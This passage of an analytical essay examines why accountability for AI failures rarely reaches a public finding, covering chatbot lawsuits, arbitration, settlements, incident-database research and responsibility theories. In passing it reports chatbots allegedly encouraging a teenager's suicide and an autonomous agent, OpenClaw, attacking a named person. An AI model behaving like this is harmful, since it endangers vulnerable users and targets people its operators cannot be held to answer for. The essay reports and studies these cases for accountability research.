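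OpenAI also said the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court fuller logs under seal. Keeping the logs private protects a teenager who can't consent to their release, but it also prevents outsiders from telling which side has described the conversations more accurately.

OpenAI's answer seems to be the last major public step in the Raines' case, and no verdict or settlement appears to have followed. Similar lawsuits have multiplied. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a California state court combined one such case with a dozen others. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

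### Why few disputes reach a public finding

The verdict came more than six years after the crash in Key Largo, and the plaintiffs had to pay for experts throughout. American lawyers usually take injury cases for a share of any award, so they have good reason to turn down a claim that would cost more to prove than it could bring in. A death or severe injury can justify the expense, but Moffatt's claim for C$812 was worth bringing only because he could use a cheap small-claims tribunal.

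Many companies put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, which can keep other disputes out of court. An arbitrator hears the case in private, usually without publishing a decision, and the losing side has little chance to appeal. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper for a small claim, but it leaves no record that the next injured person can use. Benavides and Angulo had no agreement with Tesla that could have sent them to arbitration, but people who sue over a chatbot have often accepted the company's terms. One mother who sued Character.AI told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company had tried to force her into arbitration because of terms her son had accepted at 15.

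Even in open court, judges can let the parties keep documents confidential while they prepare for trial. Much of that evidence becomes public only if a lawyer uses it at trial, so a settlement can keep it private permanently. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also end in a settlement that keeps evidence private.

The defendant also has some say in whether there is a verdict. Autoblog reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes. If Tesla had accepted, the jury would not have divided the blame, and the public might not have learned about the missing data.

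A verdict can encourage settlements in later cases, because it gives both sides a better idea of what a jury might award. According to Hilbert, the first jury in a case about social media design found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026) reports that YouTube then settled with another young plaintiff before his trial.

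### Why a family might still settle

A public finding helps other people, but the plaintiffs bear the delay and risk of getting one. Garcia settled about 15 months after suing. The Benavides plaintiffs won, but more than seven years after the crash, an appeals court could still overturn their award. Garcia could also have lost on the speech question, and a trial would have made her son's private conversations public. It would be unreasonable to expect a grieving parent to take those risks to clarify the law.

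A settlement can also include changes to a product, which a jury awarding damages can't order. It isn't known whether Garcia's did. Character.AI made its most visible changes earlier, while the lawsuits were still going on. It announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024 and said in autumn 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Thubron reports that the Raine lawsuit led OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. The Los Angeles Times credits the high-profile cases against Character.AI with prompting new chatbot safety bills in California.

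Companies can reverse voluntary changes, and OpenAI relaxed some of its new restrictions on mental health topics within about a month. A family with a strong case could ask for binding changes to the product and an agreed public statement of what the company knew, while keeping the payment and the private conversations confidential. The family might have to accept less money, since a company that expects more lawsuits has good reason to pay more for full confidentiality.

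## Do the published cases show a general pattern?

Verdicts and public inquiries deal with one failure at a time, so researchers who want to compare many often use the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports, mostly from the press, about harm and near misses involving AI. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where airlines learn from each other's accidents. Aviation databases contain the findings of specialist investigators, but news stories rarely explain what went wrong technically. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) therefore uses the database to study how people and organisations respond after a failure.

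### Who responds after a failure

The researchers analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. For each incident, they noted whether the database listed the developer and the deployer, and whether the two were the same. They also sorted the victims into groups, such as users, employees and members of the public.

They then read the reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses. There were 163, covering 48 incidents, or 5 per cent of the total. The editors had intended the tag for public, official statements by whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system, but only five of the 163 reports fitted that definition. (The paper once gives the total as 64, but its other figures match 163.)

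Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming someone else. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of running AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis prediction tool that made far more errors in a hospital than advertised pointed out that customers could adjust it.

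Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of launch, and Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve in their official statements but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

### Does it help to know who was responsible?

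The database names both the developer and the deployer in 71.5 per cent of the incidents. Richards and colleagues conclude that having a known party does not make a response more likely, and they see some evidence that it makes one less likely.

| Type of incident | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer are the same | 45% | 33% |
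| Neither is known | 9.4% | 29% |

The tagged reports in the second row record other people's reactions, because an unknown person cannot issue an official statement. Deepfakes were involved in about 80 per cent of the incidents with no known party. In one, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The database has 21 tagged responses to it. Parents organised, the police investigated, and a 14-year-old victim lobbied in Washington for a new law. The public response was strong but included no explanation from whoever made the images.

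These incidents also distort the first row. Without them, about 34 incidents with a response remain, and the developer and deployer were the same in about 16 of those, or 47 per cent. The figure for all remaining incidents, with or without a response, is about 50 per cent, so the gap almost disappears. The data therefore do not show that known companies respond less often than others. But even companies that everyone could name rarely gave an official account that reached the database, which supports the narrower claim that knowing whom to ask is not enough.

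Outside pressure seems to matter more. Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had harmed users with a system it both built and ran. In three, the authorities held the company to account, partly through existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly offered a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. More powerful victims may also get a stronger response. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. That is only one pair of cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

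Counting official statements is also a poor way to measure accountability. As far as the tribunal's decision shows, Air Canada made no public statement of this kind about its chatbot, but it still had to defend itself and pay.

### Lessons from industrial disasters

Kroll and colleagues look for a pattern in older disasters, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Several engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead under pressure. In most of the disasters Kroll and colleagues discuss, someone inside the organisation knew of the hazard, but the organisation had reasons not to act on it. They describe six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, most of which have a close match among AI failures.

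| Lesson | Industrial example | Similar AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the danger to Challenger was scattered across teams | AISI was slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved |
| Incentives outweigh safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Robodebt's promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process |
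| Constant rush erodes safety margins | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which later sank | OpenAI executives reportedly told worried employees that tests had to move as fast as possible |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test exposed a weakness | An Australian department left unwelcome legal advice in draft |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe whole | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted dangerously | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency brakes because the two systems interfered with each other |
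| Designers pass responsibility to operators and users | The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took much of the blame | Uber relied on one safety driver to catch the software's mistakes |

Kroll and colleagues call the last of these "Kick the Can". Suppose a hospital gives nurses a chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. If a nurse misses the error, the hospital can blame the nurse, who may not have had the information needed to catch it. A better approach, based on a design principle from 1915, is to build a machine so that a worker cannot run it without taking the safety step. Amazon did something similar when it made peer review compulsory after the Kiro interruption.

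Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is too new for such methods. Large internet companies already keep complicated software running by agreeing in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company makes this difficult and requires a written review. Importantly, managers commit themselves before the pressure to launch begins. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a commitment of this kind, and a clear rule might have made the decision of 27 June much easier for its staff.

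Hindsight may bias this evidence. After a disaster, investigators search for warnings and usually find some, but organisations also receive many warnings that come to nothing. Kroll and colleagues chose their examples because something had gone badly wrong, and they do not count the companies that rushed, ignored complaints and had no accident. Their six lessons make a good list of things to check, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

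Their approach to blame also has a limit. They recommend assuming that people generally act in good faith and investigating failures to improve the system. This suits a case where an engineer missed an alert, but not Robodebt, where investigators found that two senior officials had knowingly misled others. Improving the procedures would not have been a sufficient response to that.

### Can accountability be impossible?

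In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements rule out accountability altogether. If so, improving organisational habits may not be enough to fix the problem. Their framework draws on 15 papers, which they found by screening 472 papers on AI or algorithms that used "unaccountable" or a related word, then following up citations. They also reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical background, seven had a legal background, and seven worked on the social side of AI.

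From this material they drew 20 conditions that undermine accountability. One is a supply chain in which each company can blame the next. Another is a person who is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. The interviews also revealed a condition that was missing from the papers: people who build or run AI systems may never have heard of the standards that apply to them.

Nguyen and colleagues turned each of the 20 conditions into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Using three public sources, they detected 17 of the conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgement, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

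The score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues did not test an ordinary system, which might have scored five or 15. They describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, and they accept that this may partly explain the result. The literature search also favoured papers about accountability failing, because it required a word like "unaccountable".

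A high score would not prove that accountability was impossible. Several of the questions are about whether the AI itself could bear accountability. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed those too, but Moffatt won because the airline could answer for it. In the OpenClaw case, the most damaging problem was that nobody knew who the operator was. Nguyen and colleagues also count the fact that nobody tried a legal remedy as evidence, though one may have been available.

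They concede that most of their conditions are "theoretically achievable", meaning that new rules or incentives could overcome them. They consider accountability truly impossible only when people try to hold the AI itself accountable, and for those cases they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault. They still claim that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays the same. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a change. If a judge's order that a website reveal an operator's name counts as one, the claim is true almost by definition. If it doesn't, because the court already existed, the claim is probably false for OpenClaw.

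*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, claiming to prove mathematically that accountability is impossible under certain conditions. Such a proof applies only to cases that meet those conditions, so it cannot by itself show whether anyone could have been held accountable for a particular failure.

### Too many people to blame

Cooper and colleagues treat Nissenbaum's four barriers as obstacles that better practice and law can weaken. Other writers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that an AI system can bear no responsibility and so cannot take any away from the people who design, deploy and operate it.

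In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsible people. His argument starts with a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to an explanation from him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, this could apply to its programmers, its testers and the designers of its warning signals, among others.

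Kiener's test does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm, so it is a good reply to Matthias, who thought that unpredictable machines would leave nobody responsible. But the test is easy to meet, since Kiener allows that a person who is clearly not at fault may need to say little more than that they did their best. Even dozens of such answers would not satisfy a victim who wants to know which decision led to the harm.

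*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes cases where nobody is responsible from cases where the responsible person is hard to identify. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is responsible for dropping it, but you will probably never find out who. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after several people had made mistakes, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them had. In both the Shambaugh and Hugging Face cases, some human was responsible. Shambaugh's position was like that of the person who stepped in the gum, while OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face attack look more like the ferry case.

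*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) focuses more on agents whose owners nobody can find. It proposes ways for governments and others to hold either the AI itself or a connected person or organisation accountable. This could help if an agent controls money that a court can seize, but it would do little for someone in Shambaugh's position if the agent has none.

### Using public blame as a signal

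People often blame the AI anyway. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they think investigators should use this blame as a clue to what went wrong. They describe three kinds of complaint:

- **Ignorance.** People say they don't understand how the system reached its result, which suggests that it needs to be more transparent.
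- **Diminished control.** People say that the system overruled them or that they could not intervene, which suggests that the organisation gave it too much authority.
- **Condemnation.** People say that the system did something it should never do, which suggests that its design or use broke a widely shared moral rule.

This might have helped in the Robodebt case. Complaints from people who could not reach anyone about a debt would have pointed to diminished control, and an investigator following them up would soon have found that the department had left a telephone number off its letters. Killoran and Park also link the complaints to existing law, under which a developer may face a product liability claim and a deployer a negligence claim.

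However, people can only blame what they can see. After the Tempe crash, television viewers repeatedly saw Rafaela Vasquez looking down, but they could not see Uber's decision to remove the second employee. Some commenters sided with the agent that had attacked Shambaugh. In their main example, Killoran and Park state that nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved for UnitedHealth's patients, but the lawsuit is about whether the software made those decisions. Blame can suggest where to look, but an investigator still needs records to find out what happened. Nobody has yet shown that Killoran and Park's proposed method finds causes faster than ordinary complaint handling.

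### Why nobody can calculate how often accountability fails

All of these studies depend on failures that someone made public. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AI Incident Database reflects the interests of journalists and therefore contains too many attention-grabbing incidents. It also misses harms that build up gradually, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI. She checked her categories against 200 incidents drawn at random from the database, so her sample has the same bias. Richards and colleagues add that almost all the reports are in English and that a few people submitted hundreds of them.

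Court cases over-represent severe harm, because a small loss rarely justifies the cost of suing. Successful complaints often leave no public record. If Moffatt had accepted the C$200 coupon, or Air Canada had paid the claim, there would have been no ruling.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate how often nobody answers for an AI failure. Suppose nobody answers for 100 of the 1,000 failures in one country and 100 of the 200 in another. If journalists report half of these cases and no other failures, each country will appear to have 50 breakdowns in accountability, although the true rates are 10 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

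Published cases can also make accountability look better than it is. Some victims never learn that an AI system harmed them. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and a rejected job applicant may never know what score the software gave them. Detailed records also tend to exist where some forum was already working. According to Richards and colleagues, one researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car because investigators had published so much about it. A failure that nobody investigates may produce one news story or none.

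A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens, and comparing similar cases can suggest why one victim got an answer and another did not. To estimate how often accountability fails, researchers would need a random sample from a complete list of incidents, just as a random sample of denials could test UnitedHealth's error rate. A complete list of AI agent incidents would have to include those that the companies running the agents missed.
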